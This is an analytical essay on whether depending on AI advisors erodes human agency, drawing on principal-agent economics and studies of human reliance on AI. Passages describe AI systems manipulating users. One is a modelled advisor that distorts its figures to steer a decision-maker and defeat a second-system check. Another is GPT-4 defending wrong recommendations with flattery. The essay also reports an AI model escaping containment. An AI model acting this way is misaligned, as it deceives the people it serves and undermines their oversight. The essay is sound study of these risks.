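# Whether relying on AI advisors gives up human agency

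## The claim that relying on AI advisors gives up human control

An AI advisor is an AI system that supplies analysis, forecasts or recommendations while a human keeps the formal right to decide. Some writers on AI safety and political philosophy hold that people who depend on advice they cannot check have stopped governing themselves, even if they formally remain in charge. Others answer that people have always acted through delegates who know more than they do, and that choosing and instructing a delegate is itself a way of being in charge. The disagreement matters most where refusing the advice would leave people worse off, because telling them to switch the system off does not settle it in those cases.

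Suppose a head of government learns at two in the morning that a neighbouring state is moving troops towards the border. Her defence ministry's AI advisor has analysed the satellite images, radio intercepts and shipping data. It puts the chance of an attack before dawn at 70 per cent and recommends dispersing the air force and closing a strait to foreign ships. Her staff would need four days to retrace the analysis, and they have about three hours. She asks a few questions, gets clear answers, and signs the order. The order is legally hers, but if the advisor had recommended leaving the aircraft and the strait alone, and had answered her questions just as clearly, she would have approved that instead.

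### The trap argument

The case is invented. The trap argument generalises it:

1. Rival AI systems act faster than unaided humans can assess what is happening.
2. People who refuse AI analysis therefore lose to rivals who use it.
3. People who use the analysis but cannot check it do what it implies.
4. Doing what an uncheckable analysis implies is not exercising agency.

So people who face AI-equipped rivals lose either the contest or their agency.

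The conclusion would follow even if the advisor were well-intentioned, honest and always right, so better AI systems would not obviously help people keep control.

Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about competition. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opens with a version of both, claiming that people who try to keep deciding for themselves will find it "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as the technology improves, and on a growing number of questions. The essay does not argue for this claim. It is mainly about AI developers who hand their own systems virtually all of the work of building successor systems, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions, so applying it to a head of government requires a further inference. It also includes a guess that AI systems no cleverer than the best human experts might run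 more than thirty times faster than people do. At thirty times human speed, four days of staff work would take a little over three hours.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a July 2026 incident as an OpenAI model breaking containment and breaching Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is only loosely relevant to premise 1, which is about speed, because an AI system can get past its developer's barriers without acting too fast for the people who watch it. The thirtyfold figure is directly about speed, though it is only a guess.

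Premise 2 is weaker, because there are other options besides refusing AI analysis and accepting it unchecked. Rivals can agree to slow down. A government can use a second, independently built system to look for errors in the first one's work, or use AI analysis only where its staff can test the results. Redwood Research itself would much rather gain time than defer in a hurry. The trap argument needs the extra assumption that none of these options is available when it matters.

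The reason nobody can check the analysis also matters. In the border crisis, the staff could check it if they had four days. Redwood Research worries more about work that stays hard to check however long people have, such as strategy in areas where nobody finds out for years whether a judgment was sound. Slowing the contest down would solve the head of government's problem, but it would help much less with work of this kind.

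Premise 3 depends on a gap between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided. Real authority usually goes to whoever has the information. The head of government could refuse to sign, but she would then be acting on less information than her rival has, so premise 2 would apply to her again.

### Agency, delegation and abdication

Agency is the capacity of a person or institution to set its own goals and make what happens depend on them. People can have agency without doing all the reasoning themselves. If her doctor is competent, a patient who takes a prescribed drug without understanding its chemistry still gets what she went to the doctor for, and she would have gotten a different result if she had wanted one.

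In the border crisis, suppose the head of government wants above all to avoid a war and cares about the strait second. If the advisor takes her ranking as an input, reversing it might well change the recommendation, in which case the outcome depends on her ends even though she checked nothing. If the ranking came from the developer's training process, or from a source no one can identify, her signature contributes very little. The story doesn't specify where the ranking came from, which is already a problem for premise 4, under which she is condemned in both cases.

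A principal is a person or body that has a delegate act on its behalf. The principal gives the delegate a mandate, meaning a goal, a scope and limits. A landowner who hires a farm manager might tell him to make a profit on the barley, leave the woodland alone and borrow no more than a fixed sum. This is delegation as long as she can direct him, judge his work and take the job back. It becomes abdication when the outcome no longer depends on her goals or judgment, as when she lives abroad, signs whatever he sends her and could not tell a bad harvest from theft. She remains the legal owner throughout, and she may have lost control gradually rather than on any particular day.

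The head of government is somewhere in between. She has the legal authority to direct, judge and overrule the advisor, but before dawn she has no way to judge it and can overrule it only by deciding without the information she needs.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three losses that people tend to conflate. Domination means that someone else holds illegitimate power over a person. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement means that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, whereas the trap argument concerns people who hand it over, but the categories still apply. The trap argument predicts something closest to disenfranchisement, since people might be safe and rich, with nobody bullying them, and still have no say in civilisation's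 direction. AI advisors are also well placed to shape what people believe and want. Bales notes that AI systems could steer civilisation indirectly in this way, and thinks this raises similar issues.

Bales borrows an example that counts against an overly simple reading of premise 4. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to follow the coach's instructions for the sake of their own skills and careers, and it would be strange to call them disempowered. So following someone else's judgment does not by itself mean losing agency. But the head of government is in a worse position than the players, because she has only one night to decide how far to go along with the advice, while they can first watch a coach's results over a season.

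### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

People who work on AI risk use "handoff" to mean passing control to AI systems, and some distinguish two kinds. In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems decide, in law or in practice, even if a human still approves. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do grave harm if they chose to. A programmer who accepts whatever code an AI tool suggests, unless it is plainly absurd, has made a small decision-handoff. If the tool could also have hidden a security hole that she would never find, she has made a small trust-handoff too.

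A nonprofit board can be right to trust its chief executive and still be wrong to leave the decisions to her. The board should not hire a candidate who would lie to it, scheme to push out her critics and turn out to be impossible to fire. Another candidate might be honest, follow every instruction and leave the day the board asked her to, but like risk more than the board does and care about a different part of the mission. If the board left the decisions to her, within three years the organisation could become something the board never intended.

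The argument that relying on AI advisors is a trap concerns people handing over their decisions. An advisor that could never harm anyone directly might still end up making every decision. In practice, this loss of control and the risk of harm often occur together, because staff who cannot check an honest analysis also cannot spot a doctored one.

Critics of this vocabulary object that neither term has a clear boundary. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them. But it sounds odd to say that the shareholders have handed over trust, because incentives throughout society discourage the employees from destroying the company. Without a clear boundary, nobody can say whether a forecast of handoff by some date came true, and two people can argue over whether handoff is acceptable without disagreeing about any actual arrangement.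 One suggested alternative is to ask how much oversight there is, what checks exist, and whether one AI system has control or several competing systems share it.

The objection seems right about trust-handoff, where the answer depends on how much coordinated betrayal by AI systems one thinks is possible. It has less force against decision-handoff, because researchers can test whether people are rubber-stamping by giving them bad recommendations and seeing whether they approve them as readily as good ones. Some cases are harder to judge. If a president makes every decision himself but works from briefings that an AI system wrote, it is unclear how much control he has kept. Redwood Research treats deference as a matter of degree for this sort of reason, and allows that people might defer fully on some tasks while keeping control of others.

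### Who holds the worry

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", and 127 panellists claimed expertise in it, slightly more than the 125 who claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue their own goals.

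Loss of agency is not among the five risks that the expert panel rated most severe, nor among the five that panellists most often picked as a top concern. Competitive dynamics, the pressure behind premise 2, is among those rated most severe. On average, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, explains that an AI developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the safety benefits everyone.

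The low ranking of lost agency is weak evidence that the danger is small. Saeri and colleagues concede that their severity thresholds are easier to picture for security failures than for gradual social change, and a slow loss of control would be that kind of change. Panellists also rated severity only in fields where they claimed expertise, so different groups scored different risks.

The panellists' written comments are more useful here than their scores. One panellist expected the world to neglect the problem for five years, which might be the only years in which anyone could still prevent the worst of it. The same panellist feared that people would come to depend too heavily on millions of interacting AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to switch them off and find out what had gone wrong. In the terms above, principals would lose the power to take back what they gave.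 Another panellist held users mainly responsible and wanted them to think harder when they delegate, which assumes that people can delegate well or badly. A third held developers mainly responsible, because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep.

The study's definition of the risk covers AI systems whose decisions diminish human control, but it also covers, without qualification, humans "delegating" key decisions to AI systems. By that definition, the risk has already materialized when a government delegates a key decision, however carefully it does so. The two sides of this debate disagree about whether that is true, so the panel's concern cannot count as support for premise 4.

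Companies voice the worry as well. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which collects corporate statements on AI risk under the same definition, quotes IBM's AI ethics board as saying that autonomous agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently. It also quotes Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to armed forces, as saying that AI is most effective and most defensible when it assists human decision-making rather than replacing it. Such public positions are easy to take, but Palantir's is still relevant because it depends on a distinction between assisting and replacing. According to the trap argument, that distinction does not hold under pressure, as in the border crisis, where the software only assisted.

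### The main reply

A person or state that decides in advance, after careful thought, to let a delegate make certain kinds of decisions exercises agency both when making that choice and while the delegate acts on it. States do this when they establish a central bank or a general staff, and a pilot does it when she engages the autopilot.

This reply is an objection to premise 4, the claim that following an analysis one cannot check is no exercise of agency. According to the reply, agency may lie in an earlier decision about whom to rely on, for what, and within which limits, rather than in the moment of signing. The reply also weakens premise 3, because an analysis implies an action only in combination with some goal. A head of government who set the goal and the limits last year is therefore doing more than obeying a machine when signing tonight.

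Redwood Research's essay shows that someone can expect heavy reliance on AI and still want to limit what AI is given authority to do. The essay's stated aim is for AI systems to stay correctable by some group of humans, and for humans to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

None of this refutes premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 also raises a problem for the reply, since a government that endorses its advisor only because the alternative is defeat may have had little choice.

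## How an advisor's analysis can settle a decision that a human signs

Premise 3 looks weak if the advisor supplies only the analysis and the person who signs supplies the goal. A 70 per cent chance of attack is a reason to disperse the air force only for someone who would rather disperse it needlessly than lose it on the ground. That preference has to come from somewhere other than the advisor's estimate.

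### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, build a theory of military AI on this division of labour. They argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment, so armed forces that rely more on AI will also depend more on people. They use "prediction" and "judgment" in the narrow senses they had set out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, and judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. A decision requires data, a prediction, a judgment and an action.

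Suppose that dispersing the aircraft does 1 unit of harm whether or not an attack comes, and that losing them on the ground does 10. The head of government should then disperse them whenever the chance of attack is above 10 per cent. Now suppose she thinks dispersal would badly frighten the neighbour, and puts its harm at 8 units. The threshold rises to 80 per cent, so with a forecast of 70 per cent she should leave the aircraft where they are. The same forecast can support either order, depending on how much harm she, rather than the advisor, judges dispersal would do.

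Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that how much AI can do alone depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is. They expect it to take over logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Intelligence and planning also have plentiful data, but the judgments are difficult, so people and machines have to work together. Clear goals with poor data are dangerous because a weapon may attack the wrong target. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and judgments are difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) similarly concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasting, but that nobody can rely on it for judgment.

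On this account, the head of government should be wary of the 70 per cent figure to begin with, because the border crisis is a matter of strategy and command. That warning is fair, but the clean separation still fails. Her advisor also recommended dispersing the air force and closing the strait, and nobody can get from a percentage to a recommendation without assuming some payoffs.

Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that someone has to choose the payoffs, and in their 2020 essay they say that who does so, and when, is an open question for any given system. In their medical example, when a diagnosis leads to a clear treatment, the developer of a diagnostic system can specify the treatment in advance, leaving the doctor little to recommend. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies a good deal from patient to patient, so the doctor still has to judge. A human supplies the judgment in both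 cases, but in the first that human is the developer, so the person who signs the decision may supply none.

Judgment also takes time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who define it the same way, assume it takes effort because someone has to think through what an action would yield in each possible state of the world. They find that prediction and judgment complement each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult. A head of government with three hours to decide has as little time to weigh a closed strait against a lost squadron as she has to check the radio intercepts. Much of the appeal of a recommendation is that it spares her both tasks.

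### What the advisor settles first

An advisor that recommends nothing can still narrow a decision through what it reports. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government and has to ensure that "decision making is not delegated" to them, gives the example of public consultations. Many people write in about a proposed law, and an AI system sorts their replies into themes. This sorting requires judgment, because deciding what a rambling letter is mainly about means deciding what matters in it and leaving out the rest. Ministers then respond to the themes, and different themes might have made a different law seem reasonable.

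Civil servants who sort letters by hand lose information too, and two teams would identify different themes. benjosaur therefore concedes that a different outcome does not prove that anyone lost agency. Lost agency would show up as a shift in the spread of outcomes over many consultations, and even that shift could have another cause.

The list of options matters in the same way. The head of government might have preferred an option that the list omits, such as telephoning her counterpart first or moving only the aircraft nearest the border. She can choose it only if she or her staff think of it before dawn.

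The head of government could discount the advisor's figures, but this protects her less if the advisor can anticipate it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse an advisor that knows how a listener weighs advice and tries to bring the listener's final estimate to a chosen target. Suppose the head of government believes there are 20,000 troops near the border and gives the advisor's figure the same weight as her own. The advisor can bring her estimate to 50,000 by reporting 80,000. If she also consults a second AI system, gives it equal weight, and the advisor can predict that it will answer 30,000, the advisor can still bring her to 50,000 by reporting 100,000.

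In this model the advisor hits its target if it can predict the second system's answer and knows whether she will ask for it, and misses if it is unsure of either. A government that hopes to escape premise 2 by having a second system look for errors should therefore avoid routinely consulting a system the advisor knows well. The model favours the advisor by assuming that she never suspects it of distorting its figures. The advisor's target may also be the truth. If there really are 50,000 troops, an honest report would have left her believing there were 35,000, so the exaggeration made her estimate accurate, but it also let the advisor determine that estimate.

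### Whether an advisor can stick to probabilities

Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this is a value judgment scientists cannot avoid. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves.

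Elliott (2011) discusses a distinction between values that serve as reasons to accept a claim and values that only affect how much evidence to demand. If an advisor's developer favours a hard line and the advisor therefore announces that an attack is coming, the developer's values are serving as a reason to accept the claim, which is plainly improper. Another advisor might make the same announcement whenever the chance of an attack passes 30 per cent, because missing one would be terrible. There may be nothing wrong with that, but the head of government hears the same words in both cases and may never have agreed to the 30 per cent threshold.

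Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, scientists should assign them probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. How sure one needs to be that the batch is free of live virus depends on whether it is for children or pet monkeys, because the consequences of a mistake depend on how the vaccine is used. The hypothesis itself doesn't specify that use. People use a scientific law in all sorts of decisions, and being wrong has different consequences in each, so there is no single right standard of evidence for accepting it.

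An AI advisor that followed Jeffrey would report only a 70 per cent chance of attack. This is good practice, especially when one forecast serves several users. The air force may want to disperse its aircraft at 10 per cent, while the foreign ministry would not evacuate its embassy below 60. A system that announced "attack" or "no attack" would have to use the same threshold for both.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that the probability is 70 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 70 per cent, which again requires a value judgment. This is doubtful as logic, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without accepting a further hypothesis about her confidence. It is more accurate as a description of how an institution produces a number. A person or system has to decide which intercepts are genuine, whether shelling a border post counts as an attack,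 which earlier mobilisations resemble this one, and when to stop collecting data and report. Each choice makes some mistakes more likely and others less likely, so it is hard to choose sensibly without a view on which mistakes are worse.

This matters largely because the head of government cannot check the result. People can check a weather forecaster by looking up whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days given a 70 per cent chance, but mobilisations like this one are too rare for that. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought no one could justify a numerical probability for many hypotheses. They used other rules for such cases, such as picking the option whose worst result is least bad, which Jeffrey called a counsel of extreme pessimism. An advisor that falls back on a rule like this makes a value judgment for its user.

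Suppose the head of government has thought hard about the costs and set her threshold at 50 per cent. A report of 45 keeps the aircraft at their bases, and a report of 55 disperses them. If nobody on her staff can tell which figure is sound, the advisor chooses the outcome even though she chose the threshold. She still has some control if the figures are honest and roughly accurate, because raising the threshold to 80 will mean fewer dispersals over the years, as she intends. But if the advisor adjusts its figures to fall on one side of the threshold, moving it achieves nothing. Jeffrey's proposal therefore protects her judgment only as far as she has grounds to trust the probabilities.

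### What it costs to approve without knowing

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent, such as a chief executive and a division manager, who must choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither person would choose one without more information.

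The principal studies the projects and has probability E of learning what each is worth. The agent also studies them and has probability e of learning this. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree (0 < α ≤ 1). The principal has formal authority, so she can always refuse.

If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't and the agent has, she approves his proposal, because it is worth αB to her on average and doing nothing is worth zero. If neither of them knows, they do nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, and the principal's expected payoff, before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, is

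EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Let the agent be an AI advisor with e = 0.9, and set B = 1. The principal might know enough to choose for herself half the time, or only a tenth of the time:

| | Advisor's real authority | Principal's payoff if α = 0.8 | Principal's payoff if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.5 | 45% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| E = 0.1 | 81% | 0.748 | 0.262 |

As E falls, the advisor's real authority, (1 − E)e, rises from 45 to 81 per cent. This rise does not depend on α, which measures how well the advisor's aims fit the human's, but her loss of welfare does. Her payoff drops by 13 per cent with a well-aligned advisor and by 56 per cent with a badly aligned one. Showing that she has lost control therefore does not by itself show that she is worse off.

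With a perfect advisor (e and α both equal to 1), the principal's payoff is 1 whatever she knows. She could lose all control without losing any welfare, and the trap argument covers even this case. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something must value control for its own sake, which the model does not include.

The numbers also show why people approve advice they cannot check. A principal with E = 0.1 gets 0.1 without an advisor and 0.262 with the badly aligned one, so she is better off signing. Premise 2 therefore holds even when no rival uses the advice, because refusing it still leaves her worse off.

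That conclusion depends on α being above zero. If the option the advisor prefers could be disastrous for her, approving it blindly may be worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that the right to refuse is still useful to an ignorant principal if she can verify what the agent shows her. She can withhold approval until he rules out the harmful project. The head of government cannot retrace four days of analysis in three hours, but she could demand proof that no aircraft's route crosses the neighbour's airspace, which a junior officer can check on a map.

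The table simplifies the model by holding e fixed while E changes. In the full model, a human subordinate works harder when his boss interferes less, so his added initiative makes up for part of the control she loses. There is no obvious reason to expect this from an AI advisor. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems have no significant effort costs once built.

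The principal also studies less when her agent is more competent and when their interests agree more, and this part of the model carries over to AI advisors more easily. Suppose that the effort of studying reduces her payoff by E²/2 and that α is 0.8. Her best choice is then E = 1 − 0.8e. As the advisor improves from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9, her E falls from 0.6 to 0.28, and the advisor's real authority rises from 20 to 65 per cent. Her payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.58 to 0.76. She sensibly studies less because checking becomes less worth her time, without pressure from a rival or any decision to hand over authority.

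Athey and colleagues find a worse version of this when they change the roles so that the principal owns the AI system and a human employee works beside it. The employee makes less effort as the system improves, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". In one worked case, with α = 0.8 and the AI system having the final say, a system that finds the best option less than 75 per cent of the time leaves the principal worse off than having no system. Whether people really slacken in this way is a question for experiments on reliance. Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report on decisions to go to war, warns that decision makers who accept computer outputs without question become less likely to maintain their own expertise. In the model's terms, E would then stay low even if they wanted to raise it.

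Urgency lowers E as well. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with less time investigates less thoroughly, and that if α is high enough she approves without looking. They add that an agent with a proposal she would dislike might gain by submitting it late, though the delay could also make her suspicious.

A boss who keeps the right to overrule her subordinate may learn less from him. In the model, he may know something that would make the projects easier for her to study, but he tells her only if he expects to gain more from her informed choice than from his chance of getting his own way. With e = 0.9, the project she prefers would have to be worth more than 90 per cent as much to him as his own favourite. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule always tells her. It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI advisors. It would apply if training gave them something like a stake in having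 their proposals adopted, but the model cannot show whether it does.

The principal's greatest difficulty may be that she doesn't know α. The table treats it as given, but in practice she has to learn it by comparing what the agent wants with what she would have chosen. She can do that only when both have studied the projects, which happens with probability Ee. In the example, that is 45 of every 100 decisions when E is 0.5, and 9 of every 100 when E is 0.1. Losing control therefore doesn't necessarily make her worse off, but it makes her slower to notice when it does.

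### A committee that stops objecting

In one fictional forecast, set in July 2028, a large group of superintelligent AI systems works for the United States under instructions to obey a human oversight committee. The systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart and put it into effect. The committee does not object. Whenever it had objected before, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong and the members came to agree, so the objection only wasted time.

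The committee has full formal authority, but its E is close to 0 and the systems' e is close to 1, so the systems have nearly all the real authority. With B = 1, the committee's payoff is then roughly α, which the story doesn't specify. The members presumably think α is high, since they have ended up agreeing every time.

How much the committee members' agreement is worth depends on whether they can check the systems' explanations. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify, from soft information, which she cannot. If the systems pointed out a mistake in the committee's arithmetic, the members could redo the sum and would have learned something. If the systems gave an account of Chinese intentions that the members couldn't fault, the members might have agreed just as readily to an equally plausible false one.

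The committee's silence is also hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as a rough measure of who has real authority, but they warn that the count needs correcting because subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. Systems that knew the committee's wishes thoroughly would bring it only treaties it liked, so it would never overrule them even though its wishes shaped every clause. The committee would also never overrule them if its members had given up. One would have to see what the committee did with a bad treaty to tell the two cases apart.

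The committee knows that the systems are making the decisions, but a president who decides everything from AI-written briefings may not realise how much he has given up. One commenter on handoff terminology suggested calling this reliance on briefings "epistemic handoff", and thought it started to look like a decision-handoff in disguise.

E is supposed to measure what the principal finds out for himself, and this president has found out only what the advisor told him. His E appears high because he has read the briefing, has opinions about it, and sometimes says no. He can still overrule the advisor on values, but only over consequences the briefing mentions. For example, he may decide that closing the strait isn't worth ruining a season for the fishing fleets, but he can't raise that objection if the briefing leaves the fleets out.

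Presidents depended on briefings long before AI, and Aghion and Tirole remark that a president really controls only a few of the decisions his executive branch makes. But a president who doubts a human briefer can ask another department, an ambassador or a general. This doesn't help if they all get their information from the same AI system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military uses of AI as pushing sensing, targeting and "elements of judgment deeper into the system". The further this goes, the fewer people have seen anything for themselves. Even in the nine decisions in a hundred where the president seems to know enough to compare the advisor's choice with his own, his own choice may be based on the advisor's briefing, in which case he learns nothing about α from the comparison.

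## What studies find when people decide with AI advice

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a mixture of good and bad AI advice on reasoning puzzles, which is one way to detect whether people accept advice without checking it. The results bear on whether people get more answers right with an AI advisor and, separately, whether their own judgment still affects their answers.

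### Bad advice on reasoning puzzles

Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with ChatGPT got 71.0 per cent right when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent right when it had the wrong one.

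People with access to ChatGPT opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. People with access to ChatGPT were also more confident than those working alone (77 against 65, on a scale of 100), although about half of its answers were wrong.

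The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates ChatGPT's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Across all the puzzles, bad advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the advice made a difference only when people opened the chat, it led to roughly 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. Many of the others who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway. The effect is still large, given that people were free to ignore the advice.

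The second experiment, with 485 people, is closer to the border crisis because some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they solved 32.6 per cent of the puzzles, against 46.9 per cent for people with no time limit. The time limit didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong answers (72.3 per cent, against 74.6 without it), but it did make them less likely to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. When people under time pressure consulted ChatGPT and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8 per cent of the time. The head of government would have the same difficulty if she overruled her advisor.

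In the third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they were right. They overruled ChatGPT's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people without rewards or feedback. They still got only 45.5 per cent of puzzles right when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had to solve a puzzle without it.

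### When following the advisor is competent

Relying on an advisor is justified when a person has good reason to think it will be right more often than she would be on that kind of question. She over-relies when she follows its advice further than that reason supports. So accepting one bad answer doesn't show that she relied on the advisor too much.

Participants weren't told that hidden instructions made ChatGPT give wrong answers, so their trust may have been reasonable. Shaw and Nave say that "surrender" need not be irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Their results support this view. If ChatGPT is wrong half the time, people with access to it answer about 51 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. If they relied on it in the same way, they would do better with it than without it as long as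 it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

Overriding an advisor can also do harm. If an advisor were right 90 per cent of the time and people overruled it at the rates seen in the first experiment, then in 1,000 consultations they would reject about 66 right answers and only 20 wrong ones. They would do better to always follow it. Overruling it at those rates helps only if the advisor is right less than about 73 per cent of the time, even if everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. The rewards and feedback in the third experiment made people better at telling good advice from bad, which raises the threshold to about 84 per cent. An advisor good enough to use in a crisis might well be right more often than that.

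*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people became less willing to rely on algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, even when the algorithms still outperformed humans. In other research it cites, explanations made people rely more on AI without making the human and the AI more accurate together. Changing how much people trust an advisor is therefore no improvement unless they also get better at telling when it is wrong.

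Someone who copies every answer from an advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time will also be right 90 per cent of the time, though her own judgment contributes only the decision to copy. It is hard to see what she has lost if the question is a puzzle, since the right answer is the same whoever asks. But when a decision depends on what a person wants, an advisor can have all the facts right and still recommend the wrong thing for her.

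### Decisions that depend on what people want

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of failure in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation. Under the paper's definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone doesn't count by itself. For example, a woman who wants to protect a forest might ask a chatbot to write her comment on a plan to clear it. She is disempowered if the comment misstates her position, but not merely because the chatbot wrote it.

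Researchers usually can't tell a user's values from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when a user asks Claude to settle many of her personal decisions, even if every decision suits her. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The study also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have taken on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

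These last two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may not return to the chat to say so. Claude models also did the classifying. Their ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, where the right answer depends most on the person asking. It appeared in less than 1 per cent of conversations on software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

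In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that their beliefs are sound, because people with false beliefs usually don't know they are false.

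This matters for training because developers often use human ratings to build a preference model, which scores an AI's possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Ordinary training may therefore do little to correct the problem.

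The low rates are weak evidence against the trap argument, because this definition would not count someone as disempowered if she followed accurate advice in every part of her life, always in line with her values. Premise 4 says that such a person has stopped exercising agency. The study gives better evidence on whether chatbots replace people's goals with others, which seems rare in consumer use but is hard to detect.

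### Questioning the advisor

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and Warwick. Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and had to recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify an answer.

When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept the recommendation. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their rapport. It also defended wrong recommendations this way. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, so this is much stronger evidence of the pressure on them than of whether they resisted it.

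The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor. These are fair points, and an advisor that dropped a sound conclusion whenever someone questioned it would be useless. But if an advisor defends good and bad conclusions equally well, the questioner can't use its answers to tell which kind she has.

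The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI system criticise the first one's work. Checking facts elsewhere would have helped the consultants more than asking a better question. A second system helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes, or if the first can predict its answers, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model.

### What a human's agreement is worth

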